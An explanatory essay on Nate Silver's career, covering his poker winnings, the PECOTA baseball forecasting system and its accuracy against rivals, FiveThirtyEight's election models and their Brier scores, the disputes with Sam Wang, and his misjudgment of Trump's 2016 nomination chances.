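# Nate Silver's career: baseball statistics, poker, FiveThirtyEight and the Silver Bulletin

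## Economics, poker and the PECOTA baseball system, 1996 to 2009

Nate Silver (born January 13, 1978) is an American statistician and writer who forecasts elections and sports. People follow his forecasts mainly because of his record in two presidential elections. According to *Silver mettle* in University of Chicago Magazine, he picked the winner in 49 states in 2008 and in all 50 in 2012. Before he forecast elections, he spent several years projecting baseball players' performance, and for part of that time online poker paid most of his bills.

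### Consulting and online poker

Silver entered the University of Chicago in 1996, spent his third year at the London School of Economics and graduated with a BA in economics in 2000. In an interview with the Chicago Maroon, the university's student newspaper, he recalled taking one or two statistics courses and described himself as self-taught. He said he would start with a hunch about how something should work, then keep at it until he found the tools he needed.

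After college, Silver joined the consulting firm KPMG in Chicago and worked on transfer pricing, the prices that parts of one company charge each other. Tax rules on these prices limit how much income a company can shift between its subsidiaries. Silver told an audience at MIT that he found the work very dull, according to Davies's (2013) notes, *Nate Silver on Baseball, Online Poker, Politics and NY Times*. Some nights he played poker until morning, took a cab to the office and slept at his desk. He resigned in April 2004.

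Silver started playing poker at a debate camp where he taught and the counselors held a late-night game. In the 2021 Card Player interview *FiveThirtyEight's Nate Silver Talks About His Runner-Up Finish*, he recounts practicing on a free website, getting bored without money at stake, and accepting a $25 deposit bonus from a site he thinks was Pacific Poker. He built his bankroll from there. He mostly played limit hold'em, a form of Texas hold'em with fixed bet sizes, at the $30–$60 and $100–$200 levels. *He's So Predictable*, a 2012 Sports Illustrated profile, reported winnings of $400,000 over three years.

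Poker players make such choices by expected value, the average result of a bet if they could repeat it many times. Suppose a player must call $100 to win a pot of $300 and has a 30% chance of winning. The call gains 0.3 × 300 − 0.7 × 100 = $20 on average, so it is correct even though it loses seven times in ten. The break-even chance is 25%. In limit hold'em, the fixed bets are often small next to the pot, which lowers the break-even chance. With nine bets in the pot and one to call, it is 10%. Silver told Card Player that good players look foolish on television because they may be wrong 80% of the time in spots where they need to be right only 10% of the time. A player who is right 20% of the time in such a spot gains 0.2 × 9 − 0.8 × 1 = 1 bet per call on average. Silver returned to this way of judging decisions in his later writing on gamblers.

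A winning poker player's profit comes from other players, and the site takes a cut of the pots, so the average player loses. In 2003 Chris Moneymaker, in Silver's view a decent player who got lucky, won the main event of the World Series of Poker, and beginners, whom regulars call "fish," poured into the online games. Skill did matter. *Beyond Chance* (van den Assem and van Dolder, 2015) used hundreds of millions of records of hands played online for real money and found that players with the best results in one period were substantially more likely to be among the best in the next. But a player's profit also depends on how good the opponents are. Graph Paper Diaries' summary of Silver's 2012 book *The Signal and the Noise* gives this as the main lesson of the poker chapter: the money depended on a supply of inexperienced players, and once they stopped coming, many former winners became the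 fish.

Silver also argues in the book that almost all professionals begin their careers on winning streaks, a claim the University of Oklahoma asked its mathematics students to evaluate. One reason would be selection, since people who lose at the start rarely turn professional. He has said that he was very lucky early on, so his $400,000 probably reflects a mix of skill, luck and weak opponents, and the total alone isn't enough to work out how much each contributed.

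Silver's poker income ended after Congress passed the Unlawful Internet Gambling Enforcement Act in the fall of 2006 as part of a port-security bill. The act barred banks and credit-card companies from handling payments to online gambling companies, as Card Player's *The Inside Straight* explained at the time. Traffic to the ten largest gambling sites fell 56% that October, according to Nielsen figures in *Online Poker Playing Halved in October*, a post on a Harvard blog. PartyPoker, which promptly shut out American players, fell from 7.5 million users in September to 2.5 million. Casual players left first. Silver began to lose, partly through bad luck by his own estimate, and he quit instead of learning no-limit hold'em, the form without fixed bets.

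Silver gave his fullest account of his poker income in a 2011 post for the New York Times, which Newser quotes. He wrote that poker was his primary source of income between 2004 and 2006, though he played essentially in his spare time, and that he later lost about a third of his winnings. The magazine profile does not specify whether its $400,000 figure accounts for those losses. If $400,000 was his peak, he kept roughly $267,000.

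### How PECOTA worked

Silver built his baseball system at his desk at KPMG. He told the Chicago Maroon that all the spreadsheets looked like client work, and he hoped the system would get him out of consulting. The job also gave him access to a statistics package, according to Science News' *Scooping the political pollsters*. The Sports Illustrated profile places this work after his resignation, but that cannot be right, because the first forecasts appeared in the 2003 annual of Baseball Prospectus, a publisher of statistical baseball analysis. He named the system PECOTA after Bill Pecota, a mediocre infielder who used to hit well against the Detroit Tigers, the team Silver supported. The full name, Player Empirical Comparison and Optimization Test Algorithm, was contrived to fit the acronym.

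In an essay for Baseball Prospectus, Silver (2004) criticized the existing forecasting methods. Adjusting a player's last three seasons slightly for age and ballpark gave quite good forecasts, but the age adjustment came from an average career curve, which climbs through the early 20s, peaks at 26 or 27 and then declines. Hardly any player follows that curve. Some have their best year at 24 and others are still improving at 30, and Silver wanted a method that could distinguish between such players. Bill James, the pioneer of statistical baseball analysis, had already devised similarity scores to compare players. An earlier Baseball Prospectus system sorted players into about fifteen career paths, whereas PECOTA in effect gave every past player his own.

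The calculation begins with a baseline, an estimate of how good the player really is. Recent statistics are a noisy guide. Silver's example is a hitter with a one-in-20 chance of a home run in each at bat. Over 500 at bats he would average 25 home runs, with a standard deviation of just under five, and ten simulated seasons gave totals from 18 to 33 by chance alone. PECOTA adjusts a player's statistics for ballpark and league, then compares related ones. A player with 33 home runs and only 16 doubles was probably lucky with the home runs, because both depend on hitting the ball hard.

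The program then searches for past players comparable to the player in age, build and record. For hitters, it could draw on about 20,000 major-league seasons since the Second World War and some 15,000 minor-league seasons that analysts had translated into major-league terms. It compares production, playing time, physique and fielding position, normally over a three-year window at the same ages, and gives each past player a similarity score. Baseball Prospectus later published a Similarity Index with the names, in which a higher number meant that good matches were easier to find. Fans tend to read too much into a famous name on the list. An editor of the annual cautioned in Baseball Prospectus' *You Could Look It Up* that if Dave Winfield is the top match for a 22-year-old outfielder, one can infer at most that the system expects a good hitter of that kind.

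PECOTA bases its forecast on what the comparable players did next. For example, a hypothetical hitter has a baseline batting average of .280 and only three comparables, weighted 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 by similarity. Their averages changed by +10, −5 and −20 points in the following season, where a point is one thousandth. The projected change is 0.5 × 10 + 0.3 × (−5) + 0.2 × (−20) = −0.5 points, so the hitter's average should barely change. The three changes varied widely, though, and their weighted standard deviation of about 12 points gives a first measure of the forecast's uncertainty.

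PECOTA showed the uncertainty in its forecasts by giving each player seven possible lines of statistics, from pessimistic to optimistic, each with a probability. For the pitcher Bartolo Colón in 2004, the middle forecast was an earned run average (runs allowed per nine innings, so lower is better) of 3.71. The 90th-percentile forecast was 2.83, meaning he had a one-in-ten chance of doing better, and the 10th-percentile forecast was 5.34.

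This is a probabilistic forecast, which gives each possible outcome a chance instead of naming one result. A single season can hardly refute it, since a pitcher who finishes with a 5.50 ERA has merely done something unlikely. But one can test its calibration, the match between stated chances and results over many cases. Events given a 70% chance should happen about 70% of the time. Silver explained that an 80% chance of rain means that it has rained on 80% of the days that followed similar conditions. Likewise, about a quarter of all players should finish below their 25th-percentile line. Jensen, McShane and Wyner (2009), in *Hierarchical Bayesian Modeling of Hitting Performance in Baseball*, ran such a check on their own home-run model. Ranges that should have contained the true total for 80% of players contained it for 85.5% of 559 players in 2006, so they were slightly too wide. A cruder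 version of the model reached only 64.4% because its ranges were far too narrow.

The calibration of PECOTA's ranges was disputed from early on. In *Silver: The Science of Forecasting* (TangoTiger, 2004), a discussion on his website of the essay, the analyst Tom Tango argued that the width of a range should depend mostly on how much a player has played and will play. Even if a pitcher's true ability were known, his earned run average would fall anywhere from 83% to 118% of its expected level over 1,000 batters, and from 70% to 135% over 300. Relief pitchers face fewer batters, so their ranges should be clearly wider than those of starters, but Tango found only a slight difference in the 2004 forecasts for the Angels. He also could not see why Ramón Ortiz had a wider range than John Lackey, who had the shorter record. One reader had planned to count how many players fell below each of their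 2003 percentiles, but Baseball Prospectus had replaced those forecasts on its site with the new ones.

### Accuracy against simpler systems

Tango had a stake in the argument because he had created PECOTA's most awkward rival. Marcel, which he named after a monkey, is the most basic forecasting system he could devise. According to Baseball-Reference's *Marcel the Monkey Forecasting System*, it takes three years of major-league data, weights the latest most heavily, pulls the result toward the league average and adjusts for age. It does not use comparable players. The Hardball Times' *2007 Hitter Projections* considers a system that cannot beat Marcel not worth bothering about. ZiPS, which Dan Szymborski gave away free, was another regular competitor.

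Several people compared these systems' central forecasts with players' actual results. The Hardball Times covered hitters and, in *2007 Pitcher Projections*, pitchers. Brian Cartwright, who had built a system called Oliver, tested forecasts for 468 hitters in FanGraphs' *Projection vs Projection*. In the table, higher correlations and lower errors are better.

| Players | Measure | PECOTA | ZiPS | Marcel | Source |
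|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hitters, 2003 | Correlation with results | 0.711 | 0.692 | – | TangoTiger |
| Hitters, 2006 | Correlation with results | 0.74 | – | 0.66 | The Hardball Times |
| Pitchers, 2006 | Correlation with results | 0.451 | 0.459 | 0.432 | The Hardball Times |
| 118 home-run hitters, 2006 | Root mean square error, home runs | 7.11 | – | 7.82 | Jensen and colleagues |
| 118 home-run hitters, 2006 | Median error, home runs | 4.68 | – | 4.41 | Jensen and colleagues |
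| 468 hitters, 2007–08 | Error of group averages, weighted on-base average | 0.012 | 0.012 | – | FanGraphs |

The 2006 result for hitters is PECOTA's best. Tango calculated that luck limits any system's correlation to about 0.77 over 500 at bats. Squaring the correlations shows that PECOTA explained 55% of the differences between players and Marcel 44%, out of a possible 59%. The comparison came from a competitor, Sean Smith, whose own system scored 0.68. But it covered only a little over 100 regular players, and the gap nearly vanished for pitchers that year.

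PECOTA beat Marcel on home runs when measured by root mean square error, which squares each miss before averaging and so gives a few very bad forecasts heavy weight. Marcel was slightly closer on the typical player. Jensen and colleagues suggest that PECOTA did better on the first measure because its staff adjusted the forecasts by hand for injuries and other news. Cartwright's test is the least useful of the set. His own system came out best at 0.006, but he left Marcel out, which readers complained about, and he measured whether groups of players were too high or too low on average, which can hide large errors on individuals.

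The objection that simpler systems did nearly as well has considerable support. PECOTA's forecasts for 2004 had a correlation of almost 0.9 with Marcel's, so the two systems agreed on about four fifths of the differences between hitters. A commenter on Tango's site who signed as MGL guessed that 95% of PECOTA's success came from its being a good Marcel-type engine, and objected to strong claims for a method that outsiders could not inspect. He was most doubtful about the use of comparable players, because 10 or 15 make a tiny sample. Another reader replied that, according to Silver, the system used as many as 100. Wyers (2008), in *How projection systems work, Part I*, ranked PECOTA as the best system available but called Marcel "probably good enough." The forecaster Chris Constancio took nearly the same view in The Hardball Times' *Projection Roundtable (Part 1)*, but asked why anyone who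 could see flaws in a simple system would leave them uncorrected.

After the 2007 season, Silver himself tested PECOTA against rival systems, using a regression with players' actual hitting as the outcome and the systems' forecasts as the predictors. Basketball-Reference later praised this design because it measures which systems supply the best information. PECOTA led, with a couple of others close behind. That is probably a fair ranking of the central forecasts for hitters as a whole, but it falls short of Silver's 2004 description of the method as "leaps and bounds more representative of reality."

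PECOTA became famous for its team forecasts. Baseball Prospectus combined the player forecasts with expected playing time to estimate the runs a team would score and allow, then converted runs into wins with a refinement of a formula by Bill James. The basic formula estimates the share of games won as the square of runs scored divided by the sum of the squares of runs scored and runs allowed, so a team that scores 800 runs and allows 700 should win about 92 of 162 games. PECOTA predicted that the Chicago White Sox would lose 90 games in 2007, after winning 90 the year before, and they lost exactly 90. It predicted 88 wins for the Tampa Bay Rays in 2008, after 96 losses the year before, and they won 97. These two striking forecasts are weak evidence of accuracy, since PECOTA covered thirty teams a year. Its average error fell from 5.9 wins in 2003 to 4.3 in 2007, but in 2009 it was less accurate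 than all the other well-known forecasters.

### Baseball Prospectus

Silver sold PECOTA in 2003 to Gary Huckabay, the founder and head of Baseball Prospectus, and received a share in the business. When he left KPMG, he became executive vice president, a post later renamed managing partner. He helped manage the company, which charged readers for access to its website, and wrote more than 200 articles, including a weekly column, "Lies, Damned Lies." He told the Chicago Maroon that about 90 major-league executives received the company's work, and clubs would ask for early or more detailed PECOTA forecasts. He did some paid consulting for them, but a job with a team attracted him less because he wanted to show his findings to the public. In Davies' notes, he recalls that presenting data to a room of a dozen people was unsatisfying.

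Silver revised PECOTA each winter. He added a measure of pitchers' ground balls relative to fly balls, and a formula that used signing bonuses as a proxy for scouts' opinions. He said in the Maroon interview that PECOTA was about 98% finished and that the last 2% fascinated him. The formulas stayed secret, and Paine (2010), in *Bloops*, still called the system a black box and expected it to remain one.

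By then Silver had left. The poker law had led him to follow the members of Congress behind it. He began writing about elections in late 2007, and within a year politics was taking up most of his time. In March 2009 he stepped down as managing partner and handed the forecasts to the Baseball Prospectus staff, at first under Clay Davenport. The 2010 forecasts were the first made without him. Colin Wyers, who had thought Marcel was probably good enough, later took over the system and ran it through 2013.

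## The founding of FiveThirtyEight and the New York Times years, 2007 to 2013

On November 1, 2007, while he still worked at Baseball Prospectus, Silver began posting about the presidential race on Daily Kos, a liberal political blog. He used the pseudonym Poblano, after the chili pepper. He has said he had the idea for his own site while stranded at the New Orleans airport, frustrated with how commentators used polls and demographics. He launched FiveThirtyEight.com on March 7, 2008, still as Poblano, and named it after the number of electors who choose the president.

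His early posts dealt with the Democratic primaries between Barack Obama and Hillary Clinton. For Super Tuesday in February, he predicted 859 delegates for Obama and 829 for Clinton, and they won 847 and 834. A New York magazine profile, quoted in *Nate Silver profile* (Wei, 2008), traces his method to his observation that winter that the polls varied widely from state to state, but the kinds of people who backed each candidate changed much less. He could therefore apply the voting patterns of earlier primaries to the population of the next state. For example, if Obama had been winning 85% of Black voters and 40% of everyone else, he should get about 55% in a state where a third of the primary voters were Black.

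North Carolina and Indiana voted on May 6. Most polls had North Carolina close, but Poblano forecast that Obama would win it by 17 points, and he won by 14. In Indiana, Poblano correctly forecast a Clinton win, 51–49. The Democratic Strategist reported that he had outperformed five national polling firms. Silver misremembered the Indiana forecast in *Talking Shop* (Garber, 2008), an interview from that November, saying he had correctly picked Obama to win the state. Clinton carried it with 50.6%. Another modeler also beat the polls. *IN, NC Rehash; WV Prediction*, a post on a Harvard blog, reports that modeler's forecast of 58% for Obama in North Carolina, where he got 57.3%, and a miss of about three points in Indiana.

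Silver, who had been writing as Poblano, gave his real name on May 30. In a post that Daily Kos quoted, he said that larger outlets wanted to work with him and that it was unprofessional to keep using the name of a chili pepper. By October he had appeared on *The Colbert Report*, and FiveThirtyEight had drawn 693,216 visitors in one day, according to *Number cruncher looks like rookie of the year* (Satullo, 2008).

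### How the election model worked

Americans elect their president through the Electoral College, where 270 of the 538 electors make a majority. Nearly every state gives all its electors to the candidate who wins the state, so a forecast has to cover each state separately. In the general election, Silver relied mainly on polls. He started with a polling average for each race, adjusting the polls and giving more weight to those that were recent, had large samples and came from firms with good records.

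He then corrected for house effects, which are polling firms' persistent leans toward one party relative to other firms. Angry Bear's *The Silver Standard* quotes his 2008 rule, under which he corrected a firm's polls only when he was at least 90% certain that the lean existed, and only after subtracting 1.66 times the standard error from the lean. If a firm seemed to lean Republican by 3 points with a standard error of 1, he moved its polls by only 1.34 points. The blogger at Angry Bear wanted a stronger correction. A Daily Kos post made a different complaint, that firms hardly differed in quality once one allowed for their house effects, so Silver's pollster ratings were measuring the wrong thing.

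Many states had few polls, so Silver filled the gaps with national trends and with polls from similar states, much as PECOTA had used comparable players. He also estimated each state's vote from its demographics and past voting, and included that estimate in the average as if it were another poll.

Suppose three polls of a state show Obama at +4, +1 and −2, with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The average is +1.9. If the third firm is the Republican-leaning one above, the adjustment changes its result to −0.66 and raises the average to about +2.2. Adding a demographic estimate of +1, with a quarter of the total weight, brings the average back to +1.9. If the forecast error for such a state has a standard deviation of 4 points, Obama has about a 68% chance of winning there.

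In the last step, the program simulated the election 10,000 times, according to Poynter (2008). Each time, it drew a random result for every state, centered on its estimate for that state, gave the state's electoral votes to the winner and added them up. If Obama reached 270 in 7,500 simulations, his chance of winning was 75%. The draws for different states were linked, because polls often miss in the same direction in many states at once.

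For 2012, Silver added a national forecast based on economic data. Predictors like these, which don't come from polls of the race itself, are called fundamentals. The model relied on them at the start of the summer, then shifted weight to the polls until it used almost nothing else by Election Day. *Dickinson and Silver Take Two* (Dickinson, 2012) quotes a comment in which Silver explained that the model starts from the theory but treats it as probably wrong if the polls still disagree at the end.

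The neuroscientist Sam Wang ran a much simpler rival, the Princeton Election Consortium, and published its code. Wang explains in *Origins of Presidential poll aggregation* that he took the median of the last three polls in each state, or of the last week's polls if there were more, and converted it into a chance of winning. He did not correct for house effects because he reasoned that polling firms' errors roughly cancel and the median limits the effect of an occasional bad poll. He also avoided random simulation by writing (1 − p) + p·x^E for each state, where p is the probability of winning and E is the number of electors, and multiplying these expressions together. With two states, one with 10 electors and a 70% chance and one with 20 and a 40% chance, the product is 0.18 + 0.42x^10 + 0.12x^20 + 0.28x^30. The candidate has a 28% chance of winning all 30 electors and an 18% chance of winning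 none. Because this method treats the states as independent, Wang allowed for a shared shift in opinion separately.

### Forecasts and results, 2008 to 2012

Silver's final 2008 forecast picked the right winner in 49 of 50 states and in all 35 Senate races. It missed Indiana, which Obama won by about one point, and the single elector from Nebraska's second district. Silver expected Obama to win the popular vote by 6.1 points, and Obama won by 7.2. Silver projected 349 electoral votes for Obama, 16 fewer than the actual total. Wang's simpler method gave a final estimate of 353, or 364 when he used polls from a longer period.

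Silver's 2010 forecasts had more mixed results. In the British general election that May, he rejected the usual method of applying the national swing to every constituency, and his seat projections were worse than those of several competitors. In the American midterms, he picked 34 of 37 Senate winners and 36 of 37 governors. He forecast a Republican gain of 54 House seats, and the party gained 63.

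Silver defended the House forecast in his exchange with Dickinson. He remembered predicting 55 seats with a standard error of about 12, which puts the result two thirds of a standard error away. As Silver recalled, Wang had predicted 53 with a standard error of 2, which puts the same result five standard errors away and should almost never happen. The two central forecasts were almost equally wrong, but only Silver had told readers that a miss that large was quite possible.

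Silver's first 2012 forecast, on June 7, gave Obama a 61.8% chance of winning. That had risen to 90.9% by the morning of the election, and Obama won. In all 50 states, the candidate Silver gave the better chance won, and many readers took this as proof that his forecasts were reliable.

Counting states is a weak test of a probabilistic forecast, though. Most states were never in doubt. Anyone who had copied the 2008 map would have been right in 48 of them, since only Indiana and North Carolina changed sides, and Wlezien notes that RealClearPolitics' basic polling averages were right in 49. The count also leaves out the chances Silver gave, such as Obama's 50.3% in Florida, which is a coin toss. Soon after the election, Mooney (2012) asked how unlikely a perfect score had been. If states are independent, their chances multiply, so a forecaster with one coin toss and five states at 80% would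 call all six correctly only 16% of the time. A forecaster whose 80% favorites never lost over many elections would be giving them too low a chance.

The Brier score takes a forecaster's probabilities into account by averaging the squared difference between each stated probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Silver's forecast for Florida, the state that completed his perfect record, scored 0.247. It would have scored 0.253 if Romney had won there, so the outcome in Florida made almost no difference to Silver's overall Brier score.

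*Was Nate Silver the Most Accurate 2012 Election Pundit?* (Muehlhauser and Branwen, 2012) scored the main forecasters. The table includes Intrade, a prediction market where people traded contracts that paid out if an event happened, so the price could be read as a probability.

| Forecaster, 2012 | Brier score, presidential race by state | Brier score, Senate races | Root mean square error, state margins |
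|---|---|---|---|
| Drew Linzer | 0.0038 | – | 2.53 |
| Wang and Ferguson | 0.0076 | 0.0125 | 2.79 |
| Nate Silver | 0.0091 | 0.0448 | 1.86 |
| Simon Jackman | 0.0097 | – | 2.25 |
| DeSart and Holbrook | 0.0161 | – | 2.41 |
| Intrade | 0.0281 | 0.0488 | – |
| Copy of the 2008 result | 0.0392 | – | 3.21 |

So several academics did about as well as Silver. Linzer and Wang had better probabilities, even though Wang got Florida wrong, and Silver was closest on the margins. I would not read much into the order at the top of the second column, because Florida alone makes up more than half of Silver's score. Linzer's forecast was also steadier than Silver's. His website, Votamatic, first showed the exact result of 332 electoral votes on June 23 and hardly moved afterward, while Silver's average rose from about 300 to 320, fell to 283 after the first debate and finished at 313.

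Silver did less well in the Senate column. He gave the Republican Rick Berg a 92% chance in North Dakota, and Berg lost. That race accounts for more than half of Silver's Senate score. He also had the wrong favorite in Montana. The Democrat led the polls in both states, and Wang suggested in *Feeding Karl Rove a bug* that the fundamentals had made Silver's forecast worse, though he accepted that they help where polls are scarce.

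Silver's more elaborate method probably did improve on simple poll averages in the presidential race. Arnold Barnett compared his forecasts with RealClearPolitics' averages in *Did Nate Silver beat the tortoise?* (2013). Across 30 states the difference was small. After an adjustment for the mix of states, Silver's average error was 2.33 points and RealClearPolitics' was 2.57. But Silver was closer in every swing state except Ohio. Across the 11 swing states, the plain averages were too favorable to Romney by 2.44 points, and Silver's forecasts by 0.76. Barnett cautions against counting these states as separate successes, because Silver had in effect made one bet, that the polls were understating Obama in the swing states. If that bet had been wrong, he could have lost nearly all 11 comparisons.

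### Bias, a bet and the unpublished code

Silver had said openly that he supported Obama in 2008, and in 2012 conservatives accused him of tilting the forecast in Obama's favor. Josh Jordan wrote in National Review that Silver weighted polls by his opinion of the pollster and the result. Silver had addressed the question of bias on his own site during the 2008 campaign, writing that he tried to disclose as much of his method as possible and left readers to decide. The weights did involve judgment, but his errors don't fit the accusation, since he underestimated Obama's national margin in 2008 and slightly overestimated Romney in the 2012 swing states.

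During the 2008 campaign, Obama's staff agreed to share their private polling with Silver, who supported Obama. He saw hundreds of their polls after signing a confidentiality agreement, and readers could not know whether these influenced his judgment. His final forecast still underestimated Obama's result.

The loudest quarrel began when Joe Scarborough, a former Republican congressman who hosted *Morning Joe* on MSNBC, said that anyone who thought the 2012 race was not a tossup was an ideologue and a joke. Silver then gave Obama about a 75% chance of winning. The two were partly talking about different things, because a candidate with a very small lead can still be a strong favorite if the lead is consistent across enough polls and states. Silver offered Scarborough an even bet of $1,000, later $2,000, with the loser paying the Red Cross. If the race was a tossup, as Scarborough claimed,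 the bet had an expected value of zero. With Obama at 75%, Silver's side of the $1,000 bet was worth 0.75 × 1,000 − 0.25 × 1,000 = $500.

Margaret Sullivan, the public editor of the New York Times, which by then published Silver's blog, thought he was right about the probabilities but wrong to offer the bet. In *Under Attack, Nate Silver Picks the Wrong Defense* (2012), she argued that the offer helped critics who wanted to paint him as a partisan, and that it was inappropriate for someone the public saw as a Times journalist. Silver told her it was "half playful and half serious" and that he stood to gain nothing. Rieder (2012), in *Score This One for Nate Silver*, couldn't see why backing a prediction with money was any more partisan than making it. Columbia Journalism Review's *Audit Notes* (2012) said Sullivan probably had a point, but a very small one. Scarborough did not take the bet,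 and after the election he published what he called a "(semi) apology."

The complaint about the unpublished code had more substance. Silver described his method at length but never released the program, so outsiders couldn't rerun it. Dickinson, a political scientist, argued that without the full model, readers couldn't tell whether a weekly change in the forecast meant anything or how much weight the early polls had. He also thought that we learn little about why people vote as they do from a model that ends up using only polls.

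Silver replied that he was publishing the documentation in installments and that Dickinson had not read much of what was already there, which Dickinson partly conceded. He also argued that models said to explain 80% or 90% of election results had done far worse on elections they had not been fitted to, and guessed that a well-built fundamentals model would explain at most about 50%. That is a good argument for humility about fundamentals, but it doesn't answer the request for the code. Wang had published his code, and it is hard to see from Silver's side of the exchange why Silver could not do the same, apart from the commercial value of keeping it private.

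### The Signal and the Noise

Silver's book *The Signal and the Noise* came out on September 27, 2012. In it, he draws on baseball, elections, poker, weather, earthquakes, the financial crisis and other fields to explain why predictions so often fail. He argues that people are overconfident and make too much of the latest news. He recommends Bayes' rule, a formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives.

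One of his cases is Bob Voulgaris, a professional basketball bettor. Sports Illustrated recounts how the Los Angeles Lakers began a season badly in 1999 and Voulgaris bet $80,000 on them to win the title at 6½ to 1. He won. At those odds the bet breaks even if the chance is 1 in 7.5, or 13.3%. Suppose he had put the Lakers at 25% before the season (these numbers are only an illustration), and that future champions start this badly 20% of the time and other teams 35%. Bayes' rule gives

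0.25 × 0.20 / (0.25 × 0.20 + 0.75 × 0.35) = 16%.

The bad start justifies lowering the chance by a third, but the bet would still make an average profit of $16,000. Bettors who forgot what they had believed in October would have put the chance much lower.

Weather forecasting is the book's main success story. Forecasters get feedback every day, so they can check their calibration and correct it. They can now predict 72 hours ahead where a hurricane will land. Earthquake prediction has made no comparable progress.

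*The Signal and the Noise* entered the Times best-seller list at number 12 and reached number 4. Sales rose 800% after the election, and the book won the Phi Beta Kappa Society's science book award in 2013. The climate scientist Michael Mann sharply criticized it, objecting that Silver treated climate change, which follows from physics, much like voter behavior, which is modeled using subjective assumptions that are hard to test. In the book, Silver attacks frequentist statistics, which defines probability by how often things happen in the long run. This seems inconsistent with the rest of the book, because he judges forecasters by their calibration, which is a long-run frequency.

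### The license to the New York Times

Several media companies bid for FiveThirtyEight in 2010. Silver chose the New York Times, though it was not the highest bidder, because he wanted its reach and technical support without losing his own voice. Under a three-year license announced on June 3, the paper hosted and edited the blog but did not buy it. The first post under the license appeared on August 25.

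FiveThirtyEight's share of traffic to the Times website rose sharply during the 2012 campaign. The New Republic reported on November 6 that 20% of visits to the site the day before had included a stop at the blog, up from about 1% earlier in the year. Among visits to the politics pages, the figure for the previous week was 71%. Some of these people would have come to the Times anyway, so the figures don't measure how many readers Silver brought to the paper.

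In July 2013 he left for ESPN, and accounts of his reasons differ. According to Knight Science Journalism (2013), Sullivan wrote that he had never really fitted in and that three well-known political reporters at the paper had criticized his work to her. His approach made much of their campaign coverage look unnecessary. Silver told reporters that "this culture stuff was not a big factor" and that the executive editor, Jill Abramson, had supported him, according to a press report that a reader quoted in a comment on Mataconis' *How The New York Times Lost Nate Silver*. FAIR's *Nate Silver Didn't Fit In at the New York Times* mentions a simpler reason, that there is little to say about election polls in most years and ESPN would let him write about sports, economics or whatever else interested him.

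New York magazine attributed Silver's departure from the Times mainly to money and commitment. Abramson pushed hard to keep him, but the company's chief executive, Mark Thompson, confirmed that keeping him was not at the top of his agenda, and Silver concluded that Thompson would not pay to build up the site. This seems the most likely explanation, because it agrees with what Silver said about Abramson and because his next employer let him hire a staff of about 20.

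## FiveThirtyEight at ESPN and ABC News, 2013 to 2025

On July 22, 2013, the sports broadcaster ESPN, part of the Walt Disney Company, announced that it had bought the FiveThirtyEight site and name and that Silver would be editor-in-chief. The new site opened on March 17, 2014, with 20 full-time journalists, up from two, covering politics, economics, science, life and sports. Silver called the approach data journalism, which for him included charts, programming and ordinary reporting by people comfortable with numbers, as well as statistical analysis.

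Silver's opening essay borrowed a line from the Greek poet Archilochus, that the fox knows many things and the hedgehog one big thing. He cast opinion columnists as the hedgehogs. Paul Krugman, a columnist at the New York Times, objected that a writer needs some theory and knowledge of a field to make sense of data. Silver replied with a mock study of how Krugman's tone toward FiveThirtyEight had changed since it left the Times. The reply was funny but did not address Krugman's objection.

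An early article lent some support to Krugman's objection. The political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. argued on the new site that disasters were costing more because of growing wealth, not climate change. Climate scientists attacked the piece, and FiveThirtyEight commissioned a rebuttal from Kerry Emanuel of MIT. Silver's record with elections was little guarantee of the quality of such articles, because election forecasts can be checked against results and claims about disaster costs rarely can. Other readers found the site's wider range of topics trivial. One commenter at the Princeton Election Consortium asked, "Who cares about a best burrito contest, seriously?" (2014).

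### The dispute with Sam Wang

In the 2014 midterms, Republicans needed six more seats to take the Senate. On September 9, *Is Nate Silver a little too excited about his model?* (Wang, 2014) gave Democrats and allied independents a 70% chance of keeping control, while FiveThirtyEight gave Republicans a 64% chance of winning it. Wang used only polls and assumed that the autumn would resemble the summer. Silver's model also used fundamentals, which Wang called "special sauce."

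Silver's main complaint, in a passage that Good Authority quotes, was that Wang underestimated how far polling averages miss and so gave candidates with small leads too high a chance of winning. Silver wrote that Wang had assumed how polls behave instead of measuring their past errors. Silver's best evidence came from 2010, when Wang gave Sharron Angle a 99.99% chance of winning Nevada's Senate race, which she lost. Wang's House forecast that year also missed by several times its own standard error.

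Wang (2014), in *How Our Prediction Really Works*, answered that Silver had confused Wang's "snapshot" with his prediction for November. The snapshot estimated who would win if the vote were held that day, and it could be very precise. The prediction also allowed for later changes in opinion and for error in the final polls. On the day of Wang's reply, the snapshot gave Democrats an 80% chance and the prediction gave them 70%. Silver also mocked a snapshot that gave Alaska's Democratic senator, Mark Begich, a 99% chance of winning one day and 23% the next. Wang blamed the shortage of Alaska polls and said that a snapshot is meant to move.

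In the comments, though, Wang conceded much of the point about 2010. Before 2012 he had assumed the final polls' shared error was far below one percentage point. He now explicitly included an error of 0.7 points and would raise it to 1.0 for the last five weeks. One reader thought 2 or 3 points more likely. Under the formula Wang gave there, a one-point lead makes a party an 81% favorite if the shared error is 0.7 points and a 62% favorite if it is 2.5. Readers could argue about this number because Wang's code, unlike Silver's, was public.

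Salon (2014) reported that Silver also objected to Wang's use of polls from as far back as June and claimed that the same method would have favored Republicans at that stage of the 2012 Senate campaign. Wang (2014) replied that the method would have given Democrats about a 70% chance. He added that his 2014 prediction had stayed between 50% and 70%, which is close to a coin toss. In interviews with Talking Points Memo (2014), Silver called Wang "deceptive," and Wang complained that Silver would not engage with him directly.

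The statistician Andrew Gelman sided with Silver on the uncertainty, but was impressed that a biologist's spare-time model came so close to a much more elaborate one. FiveThirtyEight's final forecast gave Republicans a 76% chance of winning the Senate, which they did. Political Wire's *Ranking the Election Forecasts* (2014) reprinted Brier scores of 0.032 for FiveThirtyEight and 0.043 for Princeton, the worst of seven. Daily Kos had the best score, 0.024. The scores favor Silver's side only slightly, because the polls had underestimated Republicans in many states at once, and that shared error hurt the forecasters who had trusted the polls most.

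### Trump and the Republican primaries

Silver's worst misjudgment of the 2016 campaign was his August 2015 estimate that Donald Trump had a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. He made it without a model, by listing six stages at which the campaign might collapse and giving Trump an even chance of surviving each, and 0.5⁶ is 1.6%. This assumes that surviving one stage doesn't change the chance of surviving the next. But a candidate who has survived four stages is probably stronger than he first looked, so his later chances should rise.

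Trump had effectively won the nomination by early May 2016. That month, Silver wrote that he himself had acted like a pundit. His percentages were educated guesses because he had not built a statistical model of the whole nomination race, and without one he had given too little weight to Trump's long-standing lead in the polls. He wrote that he had also relied too heavily on a small number of past nominations. He still thought Trump had begun as an underdog, but with a better chance than 2%.

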